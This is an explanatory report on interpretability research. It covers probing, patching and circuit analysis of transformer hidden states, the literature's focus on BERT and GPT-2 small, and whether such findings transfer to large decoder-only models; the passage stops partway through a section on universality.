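# Extending studies of internal representations from encoder and small models to large decoder-only language models

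## Encoders, decoders and how researchers read their hidden states

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words. While it processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers for every word. These lists must contain any information the network has extracted about the sentence, such as which noun is the subject, what a pronoun refers to, and perhaps whether a statement is true. Researchers call the lists internal representations. Studying them is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

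Much of the detailed evidence about internal representations comes from BERT, which Google released in 2018, OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and tiny networks trained for a single task. The most capable models of 2026 are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and they also differ from BERT in design. Researchers therefore need to test each older finding to learn whether it holds in these models.

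### From text to hidden states

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

The attention block moves information between positions in the text, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the token at position i, and a key vector and a value vector for every position j that it has access to. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by a constant, gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head averages the values with those weights and adds the result at position i. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one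 position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which heads move information across the text while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

Both blocks add their output to the vector already at that position. Write h(ℓ) for the vector at one position after layer ℓ. Then

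h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

and, working back to the input,

h(ℓ) = h(0) + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added.

The vector h(ℓ) is the hidden state of that token at layer ℓ, and the running sum is the residual stream. In a model that predicts the next token, a final matrix turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. (Applying a similar map to a middle layer is the idea behind the tools called lenses.)

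The equation is slightly simplified because it leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors. Early transformers normalised the output of each block, whereas current ones normalise the input, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. BERT follows the early layout and rescales the whole sum after every addition, so its residual stream is less of a plain sum than that of GPT-2 or Llama. Methods that split a prediction into one contribution per component suit the newer layout better.

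### Two masks and two training objectives

If each word in "The bank was muddy" is one token, there are 16 possible pairings of a query with a key. An encoder-only model such as BERT allows all 16, because each token can attend to every token in the sentence. In a decoder-only model such as GPT, Llama or Claude, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the attention mask sets the weights of six pairings to zero and leaves 10. An encoder can therefore use "muddy" to represent "bank" as a riverbank. A decoder computes its hidden states at "bank" from "The bank" alone, so any information that "muddy" adds about the word's meaning has to go into the hidden states of later tokens.

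The training objective usually follows from the attention mask. A decoder learns by predicting the next token: from "The" it predicts "bank", from "The bank" it predicts "was", and so on. An encoder would learn nothing from this task because it can already see the next token. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead put a blank in the text and trained the network to fill it, so that "The ___ was muddy" should yield "bank". They picked 15% of tokens at random for prediction, which gives an average of 0.6 predictions for a four-word sentence, while a decoder makes one at every position. Because the blank never appears when people later use the model, the researchers replaced only 80% of the chosen tokens with it, swapped 10% for a random token and left 10% unchanged.

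The names are left over from the original transformer, which had two halves, an encoder that took in a sentence and a decoder that wrote out its translation. Devlin and colleagues note in a footnote that the version that uses only left context is called a "decoder" because it can generate text. Models with both halves are still standard in translation, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, but most large language models are now decoder-only.

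A model with an encoder's attention mask may also have trained partly on a decoder's objective, next-token prediction. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that encoders turn out better when they train first on next-token prediction and only then on filling blanks. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) gave a finished decoder of 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) further training as an encoder. It still scored below a 400-million-parameter encoder on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the first comes from experiments on the scale of 100 billion tokens in all, while Weller and colleagues allowed the conversion at most 50 billion tokens after up to 2 trillion of ordinary decoder training. The label "encoder" therefore does not fully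 describe the training that produced a model's hidden states.

### Reading out and intervening

Researchers can't tell what a list of 4,096 numbers represents just by looking at it, so they use two basic methods, which support different claims.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from hidden states. To probe for part of speech, researchers run labelled sentences through the model, save the hidden state of each word at one layer, and train a classifier to predict the labels from the saved vectors, leaving the model unchanged. If the probe labels new text correctly, the layer contains information about part of speech. If the probe is linear, meaning it only takes weighted sums of each vector's entries, the information is also easy to extract.

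However, a probe with enough capacity can reach high accuracy just by memorising that "table" goes with "noun", because hidden states usually reveal which word they belong to. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for this by giving every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and training the same kind of probe on those labels. Selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the arbitrary ones.

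Suppose a linear probe labels words as nouns or verbs with 90% accuracy. When trained on arbitrary labels instead, it reaches 60%, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 30 points. A bigger, nonlinear probe reaches 92% on the real labels and 85% on the arbitrary ones, so its selectivity is 7 points. The bigger probe is more accurate but gives weaker evidence that the hidden states encode part of speech, because it might have learned most of the real labels the same way it learned the arbitrary ones.

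Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a non-transformer language model that predates BERT, for 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Any claim that a property is encoded at a certain depth can therefore depend on which of the two measures is used.

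Selectivity assumes that only the probe can account for success on arbitrary labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption after a method that prompts the language model itself reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would usually make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way.

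Papers also use different controls to calculate selectivity. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) fitted regressions from hidden states to human ratings of words, such as how concrete or pleasant a word is, and shuffled the ratings for their control. The test words were not in the training data, so memorising could not help, and the control scores (R², the share of variance explained) were between −0.58 and −0.01. Selectivity is the raw score minus the control score, so with these negative controls it is always higher than the raw score. In Hewitt and Liang's design it is far lower than the raw score, so selectivity figures from the two designs cannot be compared directly.

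Even a perfectly selective probe can't show that the model uses the information it finds, because a layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene by changing a hidden state or a component during a run and comparing the outputs. Ablation removes part of the computation, for instance by setting a head's output to zero. Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. For example, one might run "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", copy a single hidden state from the first run into the second, and check whether the predicted verb changes from "is" to "are". Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream.

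Amnesic probing joins the two kinds of evidence. Researchers train a linear probe, take the direction w that it relies on, and delete that direction from the hidden state:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the first entry, which the probe was using, is removed and the second is unchanged. If the model then does worse at its ordinary task, it was probably using the deleted information. If its performance doesn't change, the test is inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A drop in performance is also ambiguous, since deletion can damage neighbouring properties.

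Positive results from steering need similar care. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax, cites an experiment on the decoder Gemma 2B in which pushing the hidden states of Spanish sentences towards those of English ones flipped the grammatical number of the predicted verb. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction along which the states were pushed, but it doesn't explain the whole mechanism, because an added vector can affect several features at once or work through a route the model does not normally take. Interventions are still a minority practice in this literature, at 19% by the review's count.

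Newer work on decoders often combines the methods. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patches hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning and trains probes to predict which patches will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position, a shortcut that a standard control task would have missed. To control for it, the study shuffled the success labels among states at the same position and measured selectivity, the difference between a probe's scores on the real and shuffled labels. On the scale used for those scores, guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Selectivity was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis, with means of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

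### What counts as small and large

The smallest models are toy networks of one or two layers, which are appealing because a person can write down everything they do. Ferrando and colleagues work through a two-layer network with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Information can take four routes from its input to its output: straight through, via the first head, via the second, or via both. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, has 13^12 such routes, or about 23 trillion, not counting those through its MLPs.

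| Model | Type | Layers | Width of hidden state | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformers | mostly decoder | 1–2 | varies | varies |
| GPT-2 small | decoder | 12 | 768 | 124 million |
| BERT Large | encoder | 24 | 1,024 | 336 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | decoder | 32 | 4,096 | 8 billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | decoder | 80 | 8,192 | 70 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | decoder | 126 | 16,384 | 405 billion |
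| DeepSeek-V3 | decoder | 61 | 7,168 | 671 billion |

A "large" model in an interpretability paper is usually an open decoder with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is much larger, with about 1,200 times the parameters of BERT Large. The dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) imply that it has 16,128 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

Above that size, parameter counts become harder to compare. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 alternative feed-forward blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active for any one token, so the model is much larger than Llama 3.1 70B by total parameters but smaller by active parameters. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 11.5 billion parameters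 in one typical layer, about 34 times as many as in all of BERT Large.

The newest open models also depart from the textbook design. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it called the largest open-weight model in the world (Reuters, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, 2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of the earlier text instead of consulting each earlier token. Methods that inspect which token a head attends to therefore don't carry over directly to those layers.

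Studies that compare encoders with decoders often vary model size as well. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared five encoders of 304 to 570 million parameters with five decoders of 14 to 32 billion, so their smallest decoder was about 25 times the size of their largest encoder. Differences between the two groups in such a study may be due to the attention mask, the model size, or the decoders' much newer training data.

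To isolate the effects of the attention mask and training objective, Weller and colleagues built pairs of models, each with one encoder and one decoder that otherwise share the same data, dimensions and training recipe. The pairs range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, but the sizes of most interest start at about 1 billion. Few developers have trained encoders beyond a few billion parameters, so no matched comparison is available at 70 billion.

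GPT-2 is a useful intermediate case because it is about as small as BERT and has the same causal mask as Llama. If a pattern appears in BERT but not in GPT-2, the first explanations to check are the mask and the training objective. If it appears in GPT-2 but not in Llama 3.1 70B, the cause may be size, training data, or the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A study that compares only BERT and Llama cannot separate these explanations.

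## Which models have been studied, and why

The evidence about internal representations comes mostly from older and smaller models. Researchers who study linguistic knowledge, usually with probes, have worked mainly on encoders, especially BERT. Researchers who study circuits, meaning sets of model components that together produce a specific behaviour, have worked on decoders, but mostly on small ones such as GPT-2. Extending findings about BERT to large decoder-only models therefore involves a change in both architecture and size, while extending findings about GPT-2 mainly involves a change in size.

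### Encoders in linguistic research

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 syntax articles, with a cut-off of July 2025. Of these, 59% examined only encoder transformers, 28% examined only decoders, and 13%, or about 44 articles, compared the two.

The review also breaks the articles down into 3,074 datapoints. BERT alone accounts for 30% of these, and BERT with its variants for 58%. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT) account for 62%, and GPT-2 is the only decoder among them. An article that tests many languages can skew these shares by contributing many datapoints. In one of the review's analyses, a single study supplied 77% of the datapoints on agreement. The count by article is therefore probably a better guide to what researchers have chosen to study.

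López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, found an even stronger lean. They reviewed 160 studies from 2018 to October 2024 that looked inside pretrained models for knowledge of syntax, word meaning, word structure or discourse. Of these, 122 examined BERT or one of its single-language variants, 39 examined RoBERTa, 38 multilingual BERT, 13 GPT-2 and none Llama. A study can count under several models.

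Their selection rules explain some of this. The search terms included "BERT" but no decoder by name, and the reviewers dropped papers with fewer than three citations, which favours older work. They also left out chat models, which is how most people know recent decoders. Graichen and colleagues searched without naming any model and still found that encoders dominate, so the search terms alone probably don't explain the lean towards encoders. The two reviews aren't independent, though, because Graichen and colleagues took some candidate articles from the syntax section of the earlier one.

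This mostly encoder-based literature produced two widely repeated conclusions, that language models encode a good deal of syntax and that they encode it most clearly in their middle layers. On the first, Graichen and colleagues checked 147 probing studies and found that 85% recovered syntactic information. They warn that publication bias may have raised this figure, since a probe that finds nothing makes a less attractive paper. The figure also needs care because probes succeed about equally often across syntactic phenomena, while the models' outputs are clearly less accurate on some phenomena, such as negation, than on others. A successful probe is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles a given phenomenon.

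The review also covers 140 articles that it classes as mechanistic, meaning that they examine a model's internal workings, from whole layers to single neurons. Their findings are similar, with 79% reporting clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. But only 19% of the work uses interventions, so little of this evidence is causal.

The conclusion about middle layers rests on fewer studies. Of the 56 that reported where probes worked best, more found it was in the middle layers than in any other region. Authors disagree on where the middle ends. López-Otal and colleagues suggest layers 4 to 7 for a 12-layer model like the smaller version of BERT, or about 33% to 58% of its depth. The same range would be layers 42 to 73 of the 126 in Llama 3.1 405B, though depth may not scale that way.

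### Small decoders in circuit research

Circuit research began differently from probing. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 among language-processing researchers, who then turned to BERT. The circuits programme started with image-recognition networks and moved to language models later, after GPT-2 had become available. The two communities often worked on related questions but did not treat them as one field.

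*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists seven well-known circuits, all in decoders. The review does not present the list as complete, but the list gives a fair idea of the scale at which researchers have worked.

| Behaviour | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a sequence from earlier in the text | Two-layer toy model, GPT-2 small | up to 124 million |
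| Naming the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 124 million |
| Ending a range of years with a later year | GPT-2 small | 124 million |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun after a profession | GPT-2 small | 124 million |
| Filling in argument names in Python documentation | Four-layer toy model | toy scale |
| Matching a verb to its subject | Pythia-70M | 70 million |
| Simple arithmetic | Llama 3 8B | 8 billion |

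GPT-2 small appears in four of the seven rows, and only one model has more than a billion parameters. The main exception the review mentions is a study of how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), in the second row, did most to make GPT-2 small a standard test model. It explained how the model identifies who receives something. If a text introduces Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John hands a drink to, the model predicts "Mary" as the next word. The explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues saw earlier work as either explaining simple behaviours in small models or describing complicated behaviours in larger ones "with broad strokes", and they meant to bridge the two. But GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 sizes,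 so they added a more natural task with little change in scale.

### How far research lags behind released models

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, compared the sizes of the models used in interpretability research with those of the open language models released in the same period. From the 411 works cited in the 2024 interpretability primer by Ferrando and colleagues, they kept the 184 papers from 2019 onwards that experimented on the internals of transformers with openly available weights, and recorded the largest model in each. The median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

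In some ways this method understates the gap. It counts only the largest model in each paper, even if most of the experiments used a smaller one, and it leaves out custom models, which removes many toy networks. On the other hand, the median release is a poor guide to which models people use. The time it takes to write and publish a paper must also explain some of the gap. But if that delay were constant and models kept growing at the same rate, the ratio would stay roughly constant, and it nearly quadrupled.

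The same survey compared the models' capability using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored 40% or lower, although much better open models were available by then. These figures are rougher than those for model size because BERT-style models had no MMLU results, so the researchers estimated their scores from models with similar parameter counts.

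No later study seems to have repeated the size comparison. The closest is *Modelpedia* (2026), which used a language model to extract 1,026 findings about models from 2024 and 2025 papers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The language models studied most in this catalogue are the Llama, GPT and Mistral families, all decoders. However, its findings concern behaviour as well as internals, and they come only from the roughly 15% of papers that a scoring system ranked as most relevant. A family name is also a poor guide to size, since Llama 3.1 alone ranges from 8 to 405 billion parameters. The catalogue therefore supports the idea that research has moved to decoders, but it does not show whether the size gap has narrowed.

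Research on syntax has moved in the same direction. Graichen and colleagues report that encoders dominated at first and decoders in later years. The number of probing studies on encoders fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of probing. Newer circuit research typically compares several recent model families. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, compares Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and finds that MLP blocks make up most of the components that circuits for different tasks share. Wang and colleagues could not have seen this pattern in GPT-2 small because they analyzed only attention heads. The models in this newer work are still much smaller than the largest available. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, has about 2.6 billion parameters, or about 21 times as many as GPT-2 small, while Llama 3.1 405B has about 155 times as many as Gemma 2 2B.

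### Causes of the imbalance

Graichen and colleagues say BERT dominates because it came out early, performed well and suited many research questions. It also arrived when linguists already had probes to try on it. López-Otal and colleagues trace much of the later work to a 2019 study by Hewitt and Manning, which recovered approximate parse trees from BERT's hidden states. After a result like that, other researchers have a good reason to use the same model, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a different result comes from the method or the model.

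GPT-2 had a similar head start among decoders. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released it in stages during 2019, with the 124-million-parameter version in February and the full 1.5-billion-parameter version only in November. For the first few months, researchers who wanted to study GPT-2's internals had only the smallest version.

Memory is a more lasting constraint. At the usual 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so GPT-2 small needs about 0.25 gigabytes, BERT Large about 0.7 and Llama 3.1 8B about 16. Each of these fits on a single high-end 80-gigabyte graphics card. Llama 3.1 70B needs 140 gigabytes, or two cards, and Llama 3.1 405B needs 810, or at least 11 cards, not counting the memory for the experiment itself. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the main jump in difficulty above 70 billion parameters, where researchers have to split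 a model across several machines and adapt their code to that setup. Even when the weights are open, experiments at this scale cost too much for most academic labs, according to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025).

Interventions add to the compute required because researchers repeat them for many components. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, notes that thorough patching scales poorly with model size. Patching every attention head once takes 144 runs in GPT-2 small and 16,128 in Llama 3.1 405B, or 112 times as many. If the compute per run grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, each run also takes about 3,300 times as much, and the full search would take more than 350,000 times as much. Researchers can use approximations to avoid most of these runs, but then they need a smaller model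 on which to check the approximations.

Many of the most capable models have closed weights, so outside researchers cannot study their internal representations directly. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, for example, so outside researchers can't train a probe on its hidden states. In Modelpedia, most findings that rest on interventions come from open models, while work on closed models such as GPT relies mainly on correlations. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that worries about the safety of powerful models motivate much of this research, yet researchers often cannot examine the most powerful ones. Very large open models only partly solve the problem because they need so much memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes.

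Software has further separated the two groups of researchers. TransformerLens, a popular library for circuit research, is designed for GPT-style decoders, so repeating a circuit experiment on BERT may require new code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NNsight, a library, and NDIF, a shared computing service, partly so that researchers could run the same experiment on many architectures and on models too large for their own hardware.

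Academic incentives probably also matter. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability papers can get published for a new method without any practical demonstration. If a result on GPT-2 small is enough for publication, researchers have little reason to pay for the same experiment on a model thousands of times larger.

### The case for small models

Some researchers choose small models because they allow checks that would be impractical at scale. For example, researchers can compare a new method's results with earlier findings on the same model. *MechRL* (2026) trained an automated agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing parts of the network that a behaviour does not need. After training on 12 behaviours, the agent found circuits for seven new ones, including the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified. All 19 behaviours came from the same network, so the test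 shows that the method works on new tasks but not whether it works on new models.

Small models also make exact answers possible. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads in GPT-2 small that passes a threshold of 0.9 on its measure, using the Mary-and-John task. It found that three heads were needed, as no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. Wang and colleagues' figure of 26 is higher because they were looking for every head that plays an important part. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads, few enough to check them all, while Llama 3.1 405B has about 130 million.

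The same study tested five models with GPT-2 small's design that a Stanford group had trained from different random starting points. In each of them, two heads were enough. The Stanford models share a training recipe that differs from OpenAI's, so it's unclear whether the recipe or chance accounts for the third head. Still, a circuit can change between models of identical size and architecture, so a difference between GPT-2 and Llama isn't necessarily due to scale. Researchers are unlikely to run the same check on a 405-billion-parameter model, because they would have to train five more copies of it.

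Even a well-tested finding about a small model may be false of a large one. Orgad and colleagues accept that simplified tasks and small models are "valuable as controlled testbeds" but warn that the insights may not transfer to realistic settings. Researchers who work with mid-sized models give similar warnings about their own results. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), for example, studied how models count the characters in a word. It used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters because experiments are more manageable at that size, and it states that the behaviour may not appear in much larger models.

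These positions are compatible as long as it is clear whether a study is testing a method or a claim about larger models. GPT-2 small is good for testing whether a method recovers heads already known to matter. Results from it are much weaker evidence about how a larger model performs the same task, and for some tasks they are no evidence at all. A model that scores close to 25% on MMLU is mostly guessing, so researchers may have no question-answering mechanism to find. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest mid-sized models that are capable for their size, such as Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B, as part of the solution, although both still performed worse than Llama 3.1 405B.

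## What it means for a finding to transfer

A researcher who explains a behaviour in GPT-2 small usually hopes to have learned something about larger models too. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what they expect to carry over. A finding made in model A transfers to model B if it also holds in B in some stated respect, and researchers who say that a finding "generalises" may mean any of four things:

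1. The method still runs. Researchers can train the same probe on B, or apply the same patching procedure, and get a result of some kind.
2. The same pattern appears. For example, some attention head in B also attends mostly to the previous token.
3. The same function sits in a comparable place, such as the same relative depth (layer number divided by the total number of layers).
4. The component plays the same causal role, so that removing it changes the output of both models in the same way.

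A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the Mary-and-John task, where the right answer is "Mary", GPT-2 small has copy suppression heads that make the right answer less likely. These heads look back at earlier words that the model is already about to predict and lower their probability. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the same heads in Pythia, a family of decoders of different sizes with the same training data. They found them, but in Pythia the heads help, because both names are already likely by the time the heads act, and the heads mostly lower the probability of "John", the name that the text has repeated. The method runs on Pythia and the pattern appears there, but the effect on the task is reversed. Removing these heads would probably improve performance in GPT-2 small and reduce it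 in Pythia.

Similar functions can also appear at different depths in different models. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two decoders for programming code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. For each of 58 elements of Python, such as loops and import statements, Wilam measured how many of the active neurons responded to the element's grammatical role and not just to its keyword. The elements ranked similarly in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for 57 elements of Rust. But this role-specific activity peaked at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and at layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, roughly 65% and 20% of their depth. Some of that gap may come from the method, since Wilam counted a neuron as active above the same fixed threshold in both models, regardless of the usual size of their activations.

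### The argument from small models to large ones

Most claims about large models that rest on evidence from small ones follow the same argument:

1. Researchers found mechanism M in model A.
2. Models A and B share certain properties.
3. Those properties are enough to produce M.
4. Therefore B has M.

The argument is valid, so any doubt has to be about the premises.

A circuit depends on the prompts researchers used to find it, so even the claim that A has M is less certain than it seems. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split four standard tasks into 32 variants and checked whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another variant of that task in the same model. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in only one direction. If a circuit for the Mary-and-John task doesn't fully cover a rewording of that task in GPT-2 small,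 it is a poor basis for a general claim about larger models.

The claim that two models share properties is easy to support, since any two transformers have something in common, but the models researchers most want to compare differ in many ways at once.

| Property | BERT Large | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | all tokens | current and earlier tokens | current and earlier tokens |
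| Training objective | fill in blanks, judge whether two passages belong together | predict the next token | predict the next token |
| Parameters | 336 million | 124 million | 70 billion |
| Training data | 3.3 billion words | 40 gigabytes of web text | about 15 trillion tokens |
| Tokenizer vocabulary | about 30,000 | about 50,000 | about 128,000 |
| Attention variant | each head has its own keys and values | each head has its own keys and values | groups of eight heads share keys and values |
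| Position information | a learned vector added to the input | a learned vector added to the input | a rotation of queries and keys |
| Post-training | none | none | training as an assistant |

BERT Large and Llama differ in all eight rows. GPT-2 small and Llama differ in six, and share only the mask and the objective.

The argument depends most on the remaining premise, that the shared properties are enough to produce M, and researchers rarely test it. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Convergent Evolution* for the way models represent numbers. The vectors that language models assign to number tokens contain repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so part of the vector for 7, for example, recurs in those for 17 and 27. Fu and colleagues found these patterns in every system they examined, from word vectors that predate transformers to DeepSeek-V3, and even in a plain count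 of how often each number occurs in the training text.

Yet a linear probe can't always read a number's last digit from a model that has the period-10 pattern. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect classification 100, the probe scored 85 on a 300-million-parameter transformer. It did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older recurrent design, trained on the same text, even though the LSTM had the stronger pattern. Adding residual connections to the LSTM raised the probe's score above chance. When the researchers trained the same transformer on text with every number replaced by a random one, drawn according to how common each number was, the pattern remained but the probe fell to chance. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the pattern, but for a linear probe to read the digit, the model also needs a suitable architecture and training text where numbers appear in meaningful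 contexts.

Identifying those conditions makes the inference to larger models much more convincing. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect probes in pretrained models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, which is unusually good evidence of transfer across scale. The probes show that this structure can be read from the input vectors, but they don't show that the models calculate with it.

Even if B does have M, M may explain less of what B does. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits for the same task have more components in larger Pythia models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined the connections shared by circuits that were found with different sets of inputs. In Pythia 70M, this shared core alone kept 71.4% of the full circuits' accuracy on one task, but in Pythia 1.4B it kept only 13.7%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the full circuits in the 70M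 model were only 42% accurate. Still, a researcher who found the core in the small model and then confirmed that the larger one had it too would have explained little of the larger model's behaviour.

### Trott's axes of correspondence

Sean Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats transfer as a sampling problem. Researchers study a few model instances, each with its own architecture, initial parameters and training data, and want to draw conclusions about a population that they have rarely defined. They also need to say what would count as the same mechanism in another instance. A label such as "layer 3, head 1" doesn't identify it, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. Trott proposes five axes along which two mechanisms can correspond.

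| Axis | What matches | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components meet the same definition of a function, wherever they are | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Positional | Absolute location (layer 3) or relative location (halfway up) | The heads are at half depth in both |
| Developmental | The point in training at which the component appears | The heads appear after 2 billion tokens in both |
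| Relational | How the component interacts with others | The heads feed a second type of head in the next layer in both |
| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or hidden states | The heads occupy the same region of weight space in both |

Trott thinks a functional match is probably the only one needed to say that two models have the same circuit. Matches on the other axes make the claim more specific and better supported. Trott also expects mechanisms to transfer best when their function concerns tokens directly and clearly helps predict the next one. The leading example is induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared before.

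For a test case Trott chose something simpler, "1-back" heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token. Researchers had already described such heads in BERT in 2019. If A(i, j) is the weight that a head gives to token j when processing token i, the head's score on a sentence of n tokens is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

For example, if a head's weights on the preceding token are 0.9 and 0.7 in a three-token sequence, its score is 0.8. Trott computed this score for every head in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using sentences from ten English stories. Trott examined nine versions of each model size, trained from different random seeds, at 16 points during training.

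Strong 1-back attention emerged at about the same point in all four model sizes, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of Pythia's training. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variance in their highest scores. The checkpoints around the onset are about a factor of two apart, so smaller differences in timing would be hard to see.

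The positions of the strongest heads agreed less well across seeds and model sizes. In the 14M model, these heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers. The positional results also changed when Trott used a different measure of 1-back attention, while the developmental results did not.

Larger models acquired the heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and peaked higher. But the peak is the score of the best head in the model, and Pythia 410M has 384 heads while Pythia 14M has 24. Some of the increase in peak score could therefore come from taking the maximum over more heads.

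The experiment tests whether the same pattern appears in each model and whether it appears in a comparable place. As Trott acknowledges, it doesn't test the pattern's causal role, because it measures only where the heads attend, not how the model uses the result. It is also a deliberately easy case, since the behaviour is simple and the models share their training data. The largest model has 410 million parameters, 29 times as many as the smallest, but Llama 3.1 405B is about 1,000 times larger than that.

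Trott argues that even if automated tools can soon find circuits in each new model directly, researchers will still need a theory of how models differ to make sense of the results. Outside researchers also can't run such tools on models with closed weights, so they would still need to extrapolate from models they can inspect.

### Universality and the Platonic representation hypothesis

Two broader hypotheses give reasons to expect findings to transfer. Barez and colleagues list both among the field's core hypotheses, but they also list generalisability among its open problems.

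The universality hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, but if it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch.

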